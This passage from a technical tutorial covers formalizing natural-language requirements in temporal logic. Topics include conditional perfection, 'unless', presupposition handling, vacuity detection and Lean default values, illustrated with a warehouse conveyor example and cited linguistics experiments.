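|---|---|---|
| At once | G(A → B) | G(A ↔ B) |
| At the next step | G(A → X B) | ¬B ∧ G(A ↔ X B) |
| Eventually | G(A → F B) | G(A → F B) ∧ (¬B W A) |

W is "weak until". ¬B W A means that B doesn't happen before A first does, and never happens if A never does. The formula is short for (¬B U A) ∨ G ¬B. The extra ¬B in the middle row rules out a result at step 0, where no earlier condition could justify it.

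"At once" means in the same step, which is impossible for a controller that reads the alarm at one step and acts at the next. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the translator has to write out any that applies. For example, G(A → (X B ∨ X X B ∨ X X X B)) requires B at one of the three steps after A.

### How practitioners read conditionals

In 2021, Jannik Fischbach and colleagues asked 104 people who work with software requirements how they interpreted 12 conditional sentences, and mapped the answers to logical formulas. Of the 1,248 answers, 51% treated the condition as sufficient but not necessary, and 46.9% treated it as both sufficient and necessary. In 13% of the answers, respondents considered the timing irrelevant. Some cue words were associated with particular readings, but people disagreed about necessity even when they knew how the system behaved.

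If every sentence had split readers in the same proportions, two randomly chosen readers would have agreed about necessity only 48% of the time. One reviewer's approval of a formula is therefore weak evidence that the next reviewer would approve it too. The survey measured what readers understood, so it doesn't show which readers understood the writer correctly.

A team can reduce the disagreement by giving each word a fixed meaning. In *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues describe sentence templates they developed at Rolls-Royce while rewriting certification rules for aircraft engine controls. "While" introduces a state, and the response must hold as long as the state lasts, written as G(A → B). "When" introduces an event, and "If … then" introduces an unwanted event, such as a sensor fault.

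The difference between a state and an event matters for the alarm, which may sound for a hundred steps. Read as a state, it calls for a response at or after every one of them. Read as an event, it calls for one response after it starts:

G((¬A ∧ X A) → X F B)

EARS also has a rule that the system must produce the response "if and only if the preconditions and trigger are true". The rule specifies when the response is required, so in the deontic notation used for "move some of the crates" it amounts to A ↔ O B. Without the trigger, the system need not respond, whereas G(A ↔ B) would forbid it to respond.

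Equivalences can also impose unintended constraints when combined. Suppose one requirement is that an engine's continuous ignition comes on (B) when the aircraft commands it (A₁), and another is that it comes on when the engine flames out (A₂). If a translator writes both as equivalences, G(A₁ ↔ B) and G(A₂ ↔ B) together entail G(A₁ ↔ A₂). The aircraft would then have to command ignition at exactly those moments when the engine flames out. If the ignition should come on only for a listed reason, the translator needs one formula that covers the whole list, G(B → (A₁ ∨ A₂)), and can add it only after collecting all the requirements that mention ignition.

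### A worked check of the necessity formula

To say that a condition is necessary for an eventual result, Fischbach and colleagues use G(¬A → ¬F B). Read aloud, it sounds right: always, if A is false, B will not eventually happen. Now take the most ordinary case, in which the alarm is silent at first, then sounds, and the system responds:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition (A) | no | yes | no | no |
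| Result (B) | no | no | yes | no |

A is false at step 0, so the formula requires that B never happen from then on. It therefore forbids B at step 2, where B happens in response to A, as it should.

Combining it with G(A → F B) makes matters worse. If A is false at step 0, B can never happen, and since every A must lead to a B, A can never happen either. A warehouse that starts the day without an alarm satisfies this specification only if the alarm never sounds, which no control software can guarantee.

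The mistake is one of direction. A result that needs a condition needs it *beforehand*, whereas F looks ahead. The formula in the matrix, ¬B W A, gets this right: there is no B before the first A, so the behaviour above passes. Some versions of temporal logic also have operators for the past. If Once A means that A is true now or was true at some earlier step, the same requirement is

G(B → Once A)

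A draft should also face a behaviour that it ought to reject. If B happens at step 0 and A only at step 1, both versions reject it, as they should. But suppose A happens at step 1 and B at steps 2 and 5. Both versions accept this, because a single A licenses every later B. If each response needs a fresh trigger, the formula has to start again after each one:

(¬B W A) ∧ G(B → X(¬B W A))

This formula rejects the second B, but it works only if B is a momentary event, such as the conveyor switching off. If B were the lasting state "the conveyor is off", every step in which the conveyor stayed off would count as a new response and require another alarm.

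### When "if" conveys "only if"

In 1971, the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky coined the term *conditional perfection* for the habit of hearing "if A, then B" as "B if and only if A". Their main example was "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars", which suggests that you won't get the money if you don't mow.

Von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, argues that such sentences usually convey something weaker. A teenager who would rather clean the garage could reasonably ask whether that would earn five dollars too. The offer rules out only that the teenager will get the money no matter what. Von Fintel compares "if A, then B" with the stronger claim "B no matter what". A speaker who believed the stronger claim shouldn't have used the conditional, so the listener concludes that there is at least one relevant situation without B. In another of his examples, an aunt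 offers a student five dollars for the second-best grade on a test. The student doesn't have to avoid the best grade to earn the money, but can expect nothing for the next grade down.

A translator can use this weaker inference as a check. If the specification forces B to happen in every behaviour, the condition makes no difference, and there is probably a mistake.

According to von Fintel, full perfection arises when the conditional answers a question that calls for a complete list of conditions. Linguists call the explicit or implicit question that an utterance answers the *question under discussion*. Suppose someone asks under what conditions Robin will come to the party, and the answer is "If there is vegetarian food". The alternatives are "if R, then Robin will come" for other conditions R, and the listener takes each one to be false, just as exh negates "all" after "some".

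Each denial alone shows only that R doesn't guarantee B. But if R can be any condition, the denials together imply full perfection. Suppose Robin came in some relevant situation without vegetarian food, and let R describe only that situation. "If R, then B" would then be true, but the listener has denied it, so there is no such situation.

Most questions concern only some of the conditions that could lead to an outcome. Someone who asks whether a phone call tonight will be annoying might be told, "I will be upset if you call me after midnight". This implies that an earlier call would not in itself upset the speaker, but an insult during that call still could. A formula stating that the speaker will be upset only if the call comes after midnight would therefore be too strong.

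Other questions don't call for a complete list. "Will the TV work if it is humid?" needs only a yes or no. "What follows if he is in Amherst?" is about consequences. Someone who wants to know where to buy an Italian newspaper needs to hear of only one shop. Von Fintel doesn't expect perfection in any of these cases.

### Experiments on the question and the speaker

In *Focus Influences the Presence of Conditional Perfection*, Farr (2011) tested the theory on 48 students in Frankfurt. In one scene, eels and pike both sell for 2.50 euros. A market worker asks either "When do I get 2.50 euros?" or "What happens if I sell an eel?" Either way, a colleague answers, "If you sell an eel, you get 2.50 euros." Across all the scenes, participants called the answer insufficient 89.2% of the time after the "when" question and 16.3% of the time after the "what happens" question.

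The psychologist Lance Rips and the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani objected that people may just have noticed that the colleague left out the pike. An answer can be incomplete without implying that eels are the only way. Farr's second experiment, with 33 students, partly meets this objection because it asked whether the answer was *true*. "No" answers fell from 89.2% to 56.6% after the "when" question, and to 11.1% after the other. The gap between the two questions remained large, but the drop after the "when" question suggests that many people in the first experiment were objecting to an incomplete answer.

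Later studies gave less clear results. Evcen, Bale and Barner report in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives* that Cariani and Rips found no effect of the question in seven experiments, and that Grusdt and colleagues found a small and inconsistent one in a study with falling blocks. Cariani and Rips had asked, for example, about all the ways a student could have done well on a test. They acknowledged that participants could easily think of other ways, such as cheating or lucky guesses, which makes it hard to take any answer as complete.

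Evcen and colleagues therefore used a small, closed set of possibilities. Participants watched a woman, Mary, press a red, a blue and an orange button while wearing headphones, so that only she could hear which animal sound each one made. Another character then asked her a question, and she always replied, "If you press the blue button, it'll play a dog barking." Participants had to decide whether the orange button would also play a dog barking, and could answer "yes", "no" (which indicates perfection) or "can't tell".

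| Question to Mary | "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Which of these buttons will play a dog sound? | 65% |
| What will happen if I press the buttons? | 29% |
| What will happen if I press the blue button? | 22% |

These figures come from 98 participants and leave out the few "yes" answers. Von Fintel's weaker inference can't explain the 65%, since it implies only that *some* button doesn't bark, and that could have been the red one. "Which of these buttons" might suggest that exactly one button barks, so the researchers also tried "which buttons" (77%) and "what buttons" (86%), and the rates were no lower.

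A further experiment, with 72 participants, varied what Mary knew. When she had tried all three buttons, 72% of answers were "no", compared with 21% when she hadn't tried the orange one. As with "some", readers can go from "she didn't mention it" to "it is false" only if they assume that the speaker knows. A technician who writes "if the pump overheats, the valve jams" after seeing one failure has given no reason to think that the valve jams only when the pump overheats.

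The amount of detail in a condition also affects what readers infer from it. In an experiment with coloured shapes, a character asked whether the triangles or the squares would bark, and Mary answered that the blue square would. In 84% of answers, participants concluded that the red square would not, although nobody had asked about colours. An instruction that begins "if the alarm in bay 2 sounds" may likewise lead readers to conclude that it does not apply to the alarm in bay 1.

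### Promises, statements and advice

The question under discussion may not be the whole explanation. Boukendour, in *Discourse conditions for conditional perfection*, proposes that people perfect a conditional when they expect the speaker to give every condition and believe the speaker can do so. Promises and threats meet both requirements, because the speaker controls the result and the listener needs to know the terms. Statements of fact meet them only in some settings. A commuter's "If it snows, the trains will be cancelled" leaves room for other causes, but the head of the railway might mean it as a complete answer when a senator asks what to expect this winter. Advice doesn't meet them, so hardly anyone takes "If you sleep more, you'll feel better" to mean that nothing else would help.

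Promises and statements allow different replies. If Al promises Bo a lift to the station in return for help with the cleaning, Bo can't very well answer, "Actually, you will also drive me if I wash the dog," because only Al decides that. But anyone may add another cause to a prediction about trains.

Boukendour's direct test is less convincing. Al asks why he should make coffee, and Bo answers that Al will get a cookie if he does. Al doesn't make any. Eleven of 14 informants concluded that he got no cookie, and the other three said they didn't know. Al's question wasn't about the conditions for getting a cookie, so Boukendour infers that the promise itself caused the perfection. But Al did nothing else for Bo in the story, so listeners who conclude only that cookies aren't free, as von Fintel's account predicts, will also expect Al to go without. A better test would have Al wash the dishes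 instead of making coffee.

The supervisor's instruction resembles a promise in that she decides what her staff must do and so knows the conditions. But her sentence most naturally answers "What should we do if the alarm sounds?", and participants seldom read "if" as "only if" in answers to questions of that form. An earlier table listed "Without an alarm, leave things as they are" as an implicature of her "if". That implicature is safe only if it means "you need not act". Read as a prohibition, it would stop the staff from switching off the conveyor at the end of a shift.

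### "Unless"

Logic textbooks traditionally translate "B unless A" as ¬A → B, the same as "B if not A". Many people hear something stronger, that B fails whenever A is true. In *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, Nadathur and Lassiter tested whether this is part of the word's meaning. They showed people 20 red and blue marbles and asked whether sentences such as "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" were true. Every red marble had a dot, so the textbook translation was true throughout. The researchers varied how many blue marbles had dots, and analysed the answers of 155 participants:

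| Blue marbles with dots | none | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted "… if it is not blue" | 97% | 67% | 78% | 75% | 79% | 67% |
| Accepted "… unless it is blue" | 98% | 41% | 47% | 49% | 66% | 15% |

If "unless" literally meant that no blue marble had a dot, everyone should have rejected the sentence when any blue marble had one. Participants accepted plainly false sentences only 2.4% of the time, yet 41% to 66% of them accepted "unless" when some of the blue marbles had dots. Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that the stronger reading is an implicature. They explain the low figure in the last column differently, arguing that "unless" by convention requires the exception to matter, and being blue makes no difference when every marble has a dot.

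With "no", participants treated "unless" and "if not" similarly when some but not all of the blue marbles had dots. Between 73% and 81% accepted "No marble has a dot unless it is blue", or the version with "if it is not". This reading suits common rules such as "No one may enter unless they have a badge", which makes a badge necessary for entry but doesn't guarantee entry to everyone who has one.

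The literal formula for "Keep the conveyor running unless the alarm sounds" is G(¬a → v), which allows the conveyor to keep running during an alarm. If the supervisor also wants it stopped then, someone has to add G(a → ¬v). Even without that addition, the complete specification should allow at least one behaviour in which the conveyor is off during an alarm, because otherwise the exception has no effect.

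Logicians sometimes call the operator W "unless", which suggests a different translation, v W a. This formula requires the conveyor to run only until the first alarm. If the alarm sounds only at step 3 and the conveyor then stays off forever, v W a is satisfied, but G(¬a → v) is violated at step 4. A supervisor who wants the conveyor back on after a false alarm needs G(¬a → v).

### Cues for choosing a formula

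Even under the most favourable conditions in these experiments, some people kept to the literal reading. The cues below therefore suggest which reading to try first, and a translator should confirm it wherever a mistake would be serious.

| Cue | Reading to try first | What to write or check |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence answers "What should happen if A?" | A is only sufficient | G(A → F B), with a deadline if there is one |
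| It answers "When does B happen?", and the writer knows every case | A is also necessary | add ¬B W A, or the version that needs a fresh A each time |
| The writer has seen only some of the cases | A is only sufficient | leave necessity out |
| It is an offer or a penalty | B is not unconditional, and A may be necessary | check that B can fail, and ask about other conditions |
| It is advice | A is only sufficient | leave necessity out |
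| Several clauses give conditions for the same B | the conditions may be necessary as a group | G(B → (A₁ ∨ A₂)) if they act at once |
| "While A" | B holds for as long as A does | G(A → B) |
| "When A", where A is an event | the start of A triggers B | G((¬A ∧ X A) → X F B) |
| "B unless A" | B holds without A | G(¬A → B), and check that A can make a difference |

### A condition lost after "or"

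A translator can also get "only if" wrong when it follows from the literal meaning. The small program from Dai and colleagues that looks for the last drop in a list is called `can_arrange`. The words that cause trouble are "or -1 if no such index exists". Let drop(i) mean that the list drops at index i, and let last(r) mean that no drop comes after r:

last(r) = for every i: drop(i) → i ≤ r

Dai and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3.6-Flash, with its reasoning mode on, for 30 formalizations. Only five were correct. Eight shared an error that always allows −1, and they can all be reduced to

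r = −1 ∨ (drop(r) ∧ last(r))

This keeps the "or" and loses the "if". The writer didn't offer −1 as a free alternative. The instruction to return the largest index still applies whenever there is one, so −1 is acceptable only when there is none. No implicature is needed to see this, because the two halves of the sentence cover separate cases:

(some index is a drop → (drop(r) ∧ last(r))) ∧ (no index is a drop → r = −1)

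There is a shorter way to write the same thing:

last(r) ∧ (r = −1 ∨ drop(r))

Every index is greater than −1, so last(−1) is true only if the list has no drop. Moving last(r) outside the "or" is therefore enough to restore the missing condition. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], which drops at index 1, last(−1) is false and the formula rejects −1. For [1, 2, 3], which never drops, the formula accepts only −1.

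The eight faulty formulas formed the largest group of equivalent answers, so taking the most common answer would have selected a faulty formula over the correct one. Dai and colleagues use this case to motivate a different check, in which the model has to express the task in two purpose-built languages. Testing −1 as the answer for a single list with a drop in it is enough to expose this mistake.

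## Formalizing what an instruction takes for granted

The supervisor assumes that the conveyor is running when the alarm sounds, and none of the formulas so far properly handles an alarm that starts while the conveyor is off. Linguists call the words and constructions that carry presuppositions *triggers*. Her instruction contains three common ones, "the", "stop" and "back", and she might add a sentence with "again" or "only".

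| Trigger | Example | What the speaker takes for granted | Condition when the system acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | stop the conveyor | there is exactly one conveyor she could mean | none (the symbol v already assumes it) |
| stop | stop the conveyor | it is running | v |
| back | move crate 1 back to the bay | it has been in the bay before | Once b1 |
| again | start the conveyor again | it has run before | Once v |
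| only | move only crate 1 | crate 1 is to move | none (it belongs in the command) |

The presupposition of "the" is easy to miss because the translator accepts it by choosing a symbol. If the company installs a second conveyor, v no longer has a clear meaning, but the formula still looks fine to every tool. (Which crates "the crates" are is a matter of context.)

"Only" causes a different problem. "Move only crate 1" forbids moving the others and takes for granted that crate 1 will move. If a translator writes down just the ban, G(¬m2 ∧ ¬m3 ∧ ¬m4), the robot can satisfy the specification by doing nothing.

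Speakers also presuppose things without using any trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of its own authors, who presuppose that their readers understand English. The supervisor likewise presupposes that the alarm works, and a search for trigger words will not find that presupposition.

### Projection

The negation test works because presuppositions *project*, meaning that they usually survive when the speaker puts the trigger inside a larger construction. For example, "If you stop the conveyor, call me" still suggests that the conveyor is running. In the 1970s, the linguist Lauri Karttunen sorted such constructions into holes, such as "perhaps", which let presuppositions through; plugs, such as "told", which block them; and filters, which let only some through. Because "told" is a plug, someone who reports "Maintenance told me that the conveyor had stopped" need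 not believe that it was ever running.

"If … then" filters presuppositions. The whole sentence inherits a presupposition from its "then" part unless the "if" part, together with what everyone knows, already guarantees it. The supervisor's "stop", which presupposes that the conveyor is running, is in the "then" part. Let e mean that the alarm starts at this step, and v that the conveyor is running. Her sentence could presuppose v, or only e → v, that the conveyor is running if the alarm starts.

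When part of an "if" sentence takes something for granted, people sometimes infer that it is true regardless, and sometimes only that it is true if the condition holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two examples. "If Theo is a scuba diver, then he will bring his wet suit" suggests that he has a wet suit if he dives. "If Theo is in a generous mood, then he will bring his wet suit" suggests that he has one whatever his mood. Linguists call the difficulty of explaining this difference the *proviso problem*. The difference is probably due to plausibility, since owning a wet suit is more likely to depend on whether Theo dives than on his mood.

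Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *Let's CONFER*, built a set of test sentences around five ways in which the "if" part can relate to the presupposition. Applied to the conveyor, they are:

| Relation of the "if" part to "the conveyor is running" | Example |
|---|---|
| means the same | If the conveyor is running, stop it. |
| guarantees it | If the conveyor is running too fast, stop it. |
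| is necessary for it | If the conveyor has power, stop it. |
| makes it likely | If crates are piling up at the end of the belt, stop the conveyor. |
| has no connection with it | If the fire alarm sounds, stop the conveyor. |

In the top two rows, the presupposition can't fail when the instruction applies. In the other three it can, so the translator has to decide what should happen when it does. Even for a fire alarm, where a listener would probably infer that the conveyor is running whether or not the alarm sounds, the formula needs only e → v. If the translator assumed G v instead, the assumption would be false every night, when the staff switch the conveyor off.

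### How reliably people infer presuppositions

Tonhauser, Beaver and Degen (2018), in *How Projective is Projective Content*, measured projection out of questions. Participants imagined overhearing someone at a party ask, for example, whether Mary's daughter had stopped biting her nails. On a slider from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), they rated whether the speaker was certain that the daughter had been biting them. The first experiment tested nine expressions, and its analysis included 210 participants.

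Mean ratings ranged from 0.76 for "only" to 0.96 for "be annoyed", compared with 0.07 for control questions that asked about the content directly. "Stop" scored significantly lower than possessives such as "Martha's new BMW", and about the same as "discover", which averaged 0.86. Most people therefore inferred most of the presuppositions, but only about a third of participants gave consistently high ratings to all nine. A second experiment, with 235 participants and 12 verbs, also found differences between expressions, and "establish" scored lowest. Neither experiment included "again", but an earlier German study cited in the paper found its equivalent more projective than "know" or "find out".

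Participants also rated whether the speaker was *asking about* the content. The less they thought so, the more certain they took the speaker to be. The correlation between the expressions' average scores was 0.85 in the first experiment and 0.99 in the second, but only about 0.45 in each when the researchers kept the questions' topics separate. A translator can therefore look for signs that the speaker is asking about the content. If the staff have been arguing about whether the night shift left the conveyor on, someone who asks "Did they stop it?" may partly be asking whether it was running.

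Tonhauser and colleagues offer two interpretations of the intermediate scores. Speakers may be committed to a presupposition to some degree, or they may be either committed or not, with listeners unsure which. On the second interpretation, a yes-or-no condition such as v has the right form, and the only risk is that the translator includes it when the speaker is not committed. If commitment comes in degrees, every such condition loses some of the meaning. The score of 0.86 is not the probability that the presupposition is true on either interpretation, because the supervisor can be completely certain that the conveyor is running and be wrong.

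People also disagree about what sentences with quantifiers presuppose. Irene Heim's theory predicts that "None of the ten conveyors stopped" takes for granted that all ten were running, while David Beaver's predicts only that at least one was. Chemla (2009), in *Presuppositions of quantified sentences*, tested 30 French speakers on sentences such as "None of these 10 students knows that his father will receive a congratulation letter". They accepted the inference that the presupposition held for all ten students 87% of the time for "each" and "no", but only 53% of the time for "less than 3", "more than 3" and "exactly 3".

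The figure for "each" is unsurprising, since the inference follows from the literal meaning. The figure for "no" is better evidence, and it favours Heim's theory over Beaver's. But the results for numbers count against any theory that predicts an "all" inference for every quantifier. "Stop" and other verbs of change seemed to give a weaker inference under "no" than other triggers, although a second experiment with ten people didn't confirm this.

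A translator of "None of the conveyors may stop during loading" therefore has some reason to assume that all of them are running. For "Stop exactly three of the ten conveyors", assuming that all ten are running would misrepresent how about half of readers understand the command. The translator can instead assume that at least three are running, which is all the command requires.

### What a false presupposition does to a sentence

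Philosophers first discussed false presuppositions with sentences such as "The King of France is bald", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell (1905) held that the sentence is false because it claims, among other things, that there is such a king. P. F. Strawson (1950) replied that it is neither true nor false. For Strawson, one sentence presupposes another if the first can be true or false only when the second is true.

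Both views extend naturally to "The robot stopped the conveyor", said of a conveyor that was off all day. The sentence is false on Russell's view and neither true nor false on Strawson's. In LTL, every behaviour either satisfies a formula or violates it, so a translator who agrees with Strawson still has to choose one of the two for this case.

Some logics have a third value for such cases, but they differ on when a sentence takes that value. In Weak Kleene logic, a sentence lacks a truth value if any part of it does. The supervisor's conditional would then lack a truth value whenever the conveyor was off, even if the alarm was silent. In Strong Kleene logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever the "then" part is, so the supervisor's conditional would lack a truth value only if the alarm sounded while the conveyor was off. That seems closer to how people understand instructions.

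Robert Stalnaker moved the question from sentences to speakers, whose presuppositions are what they expect everyone in the conversation to accept already. Heim turned this into a rule for updating a *context*, the set of situations that the participants still regard as possible. A sentence can update a context only if its presuppositions hold in every situation in it. As Simons (2022), in *On Heim's "On the Projection Problem for Presuppositions"*, explains, the parts of a compound sentence each get their own context. For "If the alarm starts, stop the conveyor", it works like this:

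1. The listener narrows the context to the situations in which the alarm starts.
2. "Stop the conveyor" then applies to this smaller set, so the conveyor has to be running in all of it.
3. The whole sentence therefore presupposes e → v, and nothing about situations without an alarm.

If the context doesn't meet the condition, listeners often add the missing information themselves, which linguists call *accommodation*. An employee who hears "Stop the conveyor" from another room will assume that it is running. Accommodation works best when the new information is unremarkable and fits what the listener already knows. A control system that can read a sensor doesn't need to accommodate and should check whether the conveyor is running.

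### Four ways to encode "stop the conveyor"

Let r mean that the system reports the conveyor was already off. Except in the goal encoding, the formulas below require the conveyor to be off at the next step, and they don't specify how long it should stay off. The goal encoding must use F instead, to leave time for starting the conveyor first.

| Treat "it is running" as | Formula | If the conveyor is off when the alarm starts |
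|---|---|---|
| part of the goal | G(e → F(v ∧ X ¬v)) | the conveyor has to start and then stop |
| a precondition | G((e ∧ v) → X ¬v) | this alarm requires nothing |
| an assumption | G(e → v) → G(e → X ¬v) | no alarm requires anything, past or future |
| a runtime check | G((e ∧ v) → X ¬v) ∧ G((e ∧ ¬v) → X r) | the system has to report it |

**Goal.** This formula expresses Russell's view, since a conveyor that stays off violates it. The result is absurd in an emergency, because the system has to start a conveyor that is already off in order to stop it. The earlier formula for the crates, G(a → F(m1 ∨ m2 ∨ m3 ∨ m4)), has the same defect. If all four crates are in the bay when the alarm sounds, one of them has to leave and come back in. Replacing e with a in the conveyor formula would be even worse, because a conveyor that had stopped promptly would have to restart if the alarm was still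 sounding.

Sometimes, though, the speaker wants the change. An engineer testing the emergency stop needs to see a running conveyor come to rest, so starting it first is correct.

**Precondition.** This encoding counts a false presupposition as compliance. It treats each alarm separately and never makes the system do something silly to satisfy the formula. But nobody learns that the conveyor was off, and the formula doesn't restrict what the system does for the rest of that alarm, so the software could start the conveyor two steps later, while people are still climbing over it.

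The v in this formula matters only because the response is due at the next step. With "eventually" instead, G((e ∧ v) → F ¬v) is equivalent to G(e → F ¬v), since a conveyor that is already off satisfies F ¬v immediately. The original literal formula for the supervisor's instruction is therefore equivalent to one with the presupposition as a precondition, although its translator never thought about the presupposition.

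An assumption specifies what the people who install the system have to guarantee. For example, they might fit an interlock that allows the alarm to sound only while the conveyor is running. Some requirements are also impossible for any controller to meet without assumptions about its surroundings.

The outer arrow is dangerous because if the conveyor is off for one alarm on Monday, G(e → v) is false for the whole behaviour, and the system can ignore every alarm on Tuesday without violating the specification. Worse, if the software can switch the conveyor off, it can make the assumption false, and the requirement no longer applies. An assumption should therefore concern only things that the system doesn't control. A safer version is (e → X ¬v) W (e ∧ ¬v), which keeps the requirement in force until the first alarm that occurs while the conveyor is off, but requires nothing after that.

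The **runtime check** is the only one of the four that reports the failure to anyone. People do the same in conversation. A handout from the EGG School (2016) describes von Fintel's test for presuppositions, in which a listener can use "Hey, wait a minute" to object to a presupposition but not to what the speaker is asserting. A report that the conveyor was off might reveal a power cut, or that the supervisor is thinking of a different conveyor.

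The check needs a sensor and someone who will read the message. For "back", it also needs records, because Once b1 depends on where the crate has been. The check must not delay the rest of the instruction, since the crates still have to move.

In the warehouse, the supervisor presumably cares more about the conveyor being off than about the act of stopping it. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, the philosopher Stephen Yablo describes sentences that still make a claim we can evaluate despite presupposing something false. Her order is similar, because anyone can tell what she would want if the conveyor were already off. That suggests a formula about the result, together with a report:

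G(a → X ¬v) ∧ G((e ∧ ¬v) → X r)

This never requires the conveyor to start, and forbids starting it during the alarm. It does require the software to be able to override a staff member who presses the start button.

### Vacuity detection

A *model checker* examines every behaviour of a design and either confirms that they all satisfy a formula or produces one that doesn't. Suppose a design cuts power to the conveyor one step before the alarm starts. Then e ∧ v is never true, so the precondition formula passes even if the programmers forgot to write the code that stops the conveyor. In 1994, Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant called this *antecedent failure*, because the "if" part of the requirement, its antecedent, is never true.

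Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published an efficient way to detect such passes in 1997. In outline:

1. Confirm that the design satisfies the formula.
2. Replace one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole harder to satisfy.
3. Check the design again. If it still passes, the replaced part made no difference, and the original pass was vacuous.
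4. If it fails, show the user the counterexample, which is a behaviour where that part of the original formula did matter.

In G((e ∧ v) → X ¬v), replacing X ¬v with "false" gives G ¬(e ∧ v). If a design satisfies this new formula, an alarm never starts while the conveyor is running, so the design passed the original formula vacuously. If the design violates it, the counterexample shows an alarm starting while the conveyor is running, and the user can see the conveyor stop as it should.

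Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later wrote in *Vacuity in practice* that studies had found engineers don't regard every detected vacuity as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity require so much computation that users may wait a long time for results they don't care about.

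The conveyor formula shows how a vacuity can be harmless. Replacing v with "true" gives G(e → X ¬v). If the conveyor is always running when the alarm starts, the design also satisfies this formula, and the tool reports that v made no difference. This is a good result, because it means the presupposition always holds.

Some formulas are vacuous whatever the design. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines a specification as inherently vacuous if changing a part of it can produce a simpler one with the same meaning. G((e ∧ v) → F ¬v) is an example, since removing the first v gives the equivalent formula G(e → F ¬v). A translator who added that v to handle the presupposition would learn from a check for inherent vacuity that it had no effect.

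Vacuity detection finds only conditions that never arise. If one alarm in a thousand starts with the conveyor running, the pass isn't vacuous, and the tool gives no warning about the other 999.

### Default values in proof assistants

Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a function normally has to return a value for every input of the right type. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, therefore assigns a default value to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. Division by zero gives 0, and so do the square root of −1 and the least upper bound of an empty set of real numbers. This way, users don't have to prove that a denominator isn't zero every time they write a fraction. Theorems that need the condition state it as a hypothesis. For example, the theorem that (x / y) · y = x requires y ≠ 0.

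Defining division by zero as 0 is convenient, but it can hide a failed presupposition. "The average weight of the crates in the bay is at most 100 kg" takes for granted that there are crates in the bay. If there aren't any, Lean computes the average as 0 / 0 = 0, so the statement is true, and "The average weight is at least 10 kg" is false. Lean raises no error in either case, even though both results depend on the value that its library assigns to 0 / 0 for convenience.

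Users can avoid this. To get the first element of a list, they can use Lean's `head`, which requires a proof that the list isn't empty. Other functions handle an empty list differently: `headD` returns a default that the user supplies, `head?` returns an explicit "none", and `head!` raises an error when the program runs. Choosing among them is much like choosing for the conveyor, and a translator who picks whichever function compiles makes that choice without noticing.

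Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give an example in which the missing presupposition makes a theorem false. They study *autoformalization*, the machine translation of natural language into a formal language, and whether its results are *faithful*, meaning that they say what the source was intended to say. The extreme-value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) A translation that looks complete is:

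for every compact set K and every function f that is continuous on K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false when K is the empty set. The empty set is closed and bounded, so it is compact, and every function is continuous on it because there is no point where continuity could fail. The statement therefore implies that the empty set contains some x, which is impossible. Adding the condition that K is nonempty fixes this. Mathematicians leave the condition out because nobody looks for the maximum of a function on the empty set.

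Here the omission makes the statement unprovable, so a failed proof may lead someone to find it. Default values can hide the same omission. Let M be the least upper bound of f on K, and consider the claim that if f(x) ≤ 5 for every x in K, then M ≤ 5. Lean sets M to 0 by default when K is empty, so it can prove the claim without the condition that K is nonempty. The same claim with −1 instead of 5 is false when K is empty, because 0 is greater than −1.

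In a pilot study by Mohammad and Sheikh, 19% of the formalizations that a leading system produced for graduate-level analysis differed from the intended meaning in at least one way. That figure includes missing conditions and other errors, such as putting "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order. In the extreme-value theorem, the wrong order gives "for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivially true, since x can be y, so a successful proof would hide the mistake.

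Their own method generates some statements that should imply or follow from the intended theorem and others that shouldn't, then tests how the candidate relates to each. For example, the faulty version of the extreme-value theorem implies that the empty set has a member. On a benchmark where the researchers deliberately introduced errors, the method caught 93% of the omitted conditions. Asking a language model to judge caught 67%, trying to prove the statement caught 62%, and checking that it was well formed caught 5%. The method's overall false-alarm rate was 3%.

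## Formalizing words that depend on context

A translator can infer from "stop the conveyor" that the conveyor is presumably running, but not which conveyor the supervisor means. To write a formula, the translator needs information from outside the sentence to determine which objects "all" or "the crates" covers, at what weight a crate becomes "heavy", which words an incomplete sentence takes from the one before it, and what a term means in a particular trade or text.

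### Which crates count

"All the crates must be inside by six" is almost never about every crate in the world. Listeners limit "all" to a smaller group, which linguists call *domain restriction*. In a formula that can speak of individual objects, the limit appears as an extra condition D:

for every x: (crate(x) ∧ D(x)) → inside(x)

A translator who reads the sentence alone and leaves out D produces a specification that requires the company's crates in other towns to be inside too. This requirement is too strong, and no controller in this building can satisfy it. In the "if" part of a sentence, the same omission makes the specification too weak. For example, in "If all the crates are inside, lock the door," the condition is practically never true without a limit on "all", so the door can stay open every night.

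The symbols b1 to b4 avoid this problem but limit the domain to four crates. If a lorry delivers a fifth crate at noon, a formula built from those symbols doesn't cover it. The supervisor may have meant the four crates she could see that morning or whatever crates are there at six, and the definition of D has to specify which.

A translator also can't always choose one domain for a whole document. In "Everyone must leave, and the fire officer must check from inside that everyone has gone," the second "everyone" has to exclude the officer, because she is still inside while she checks.

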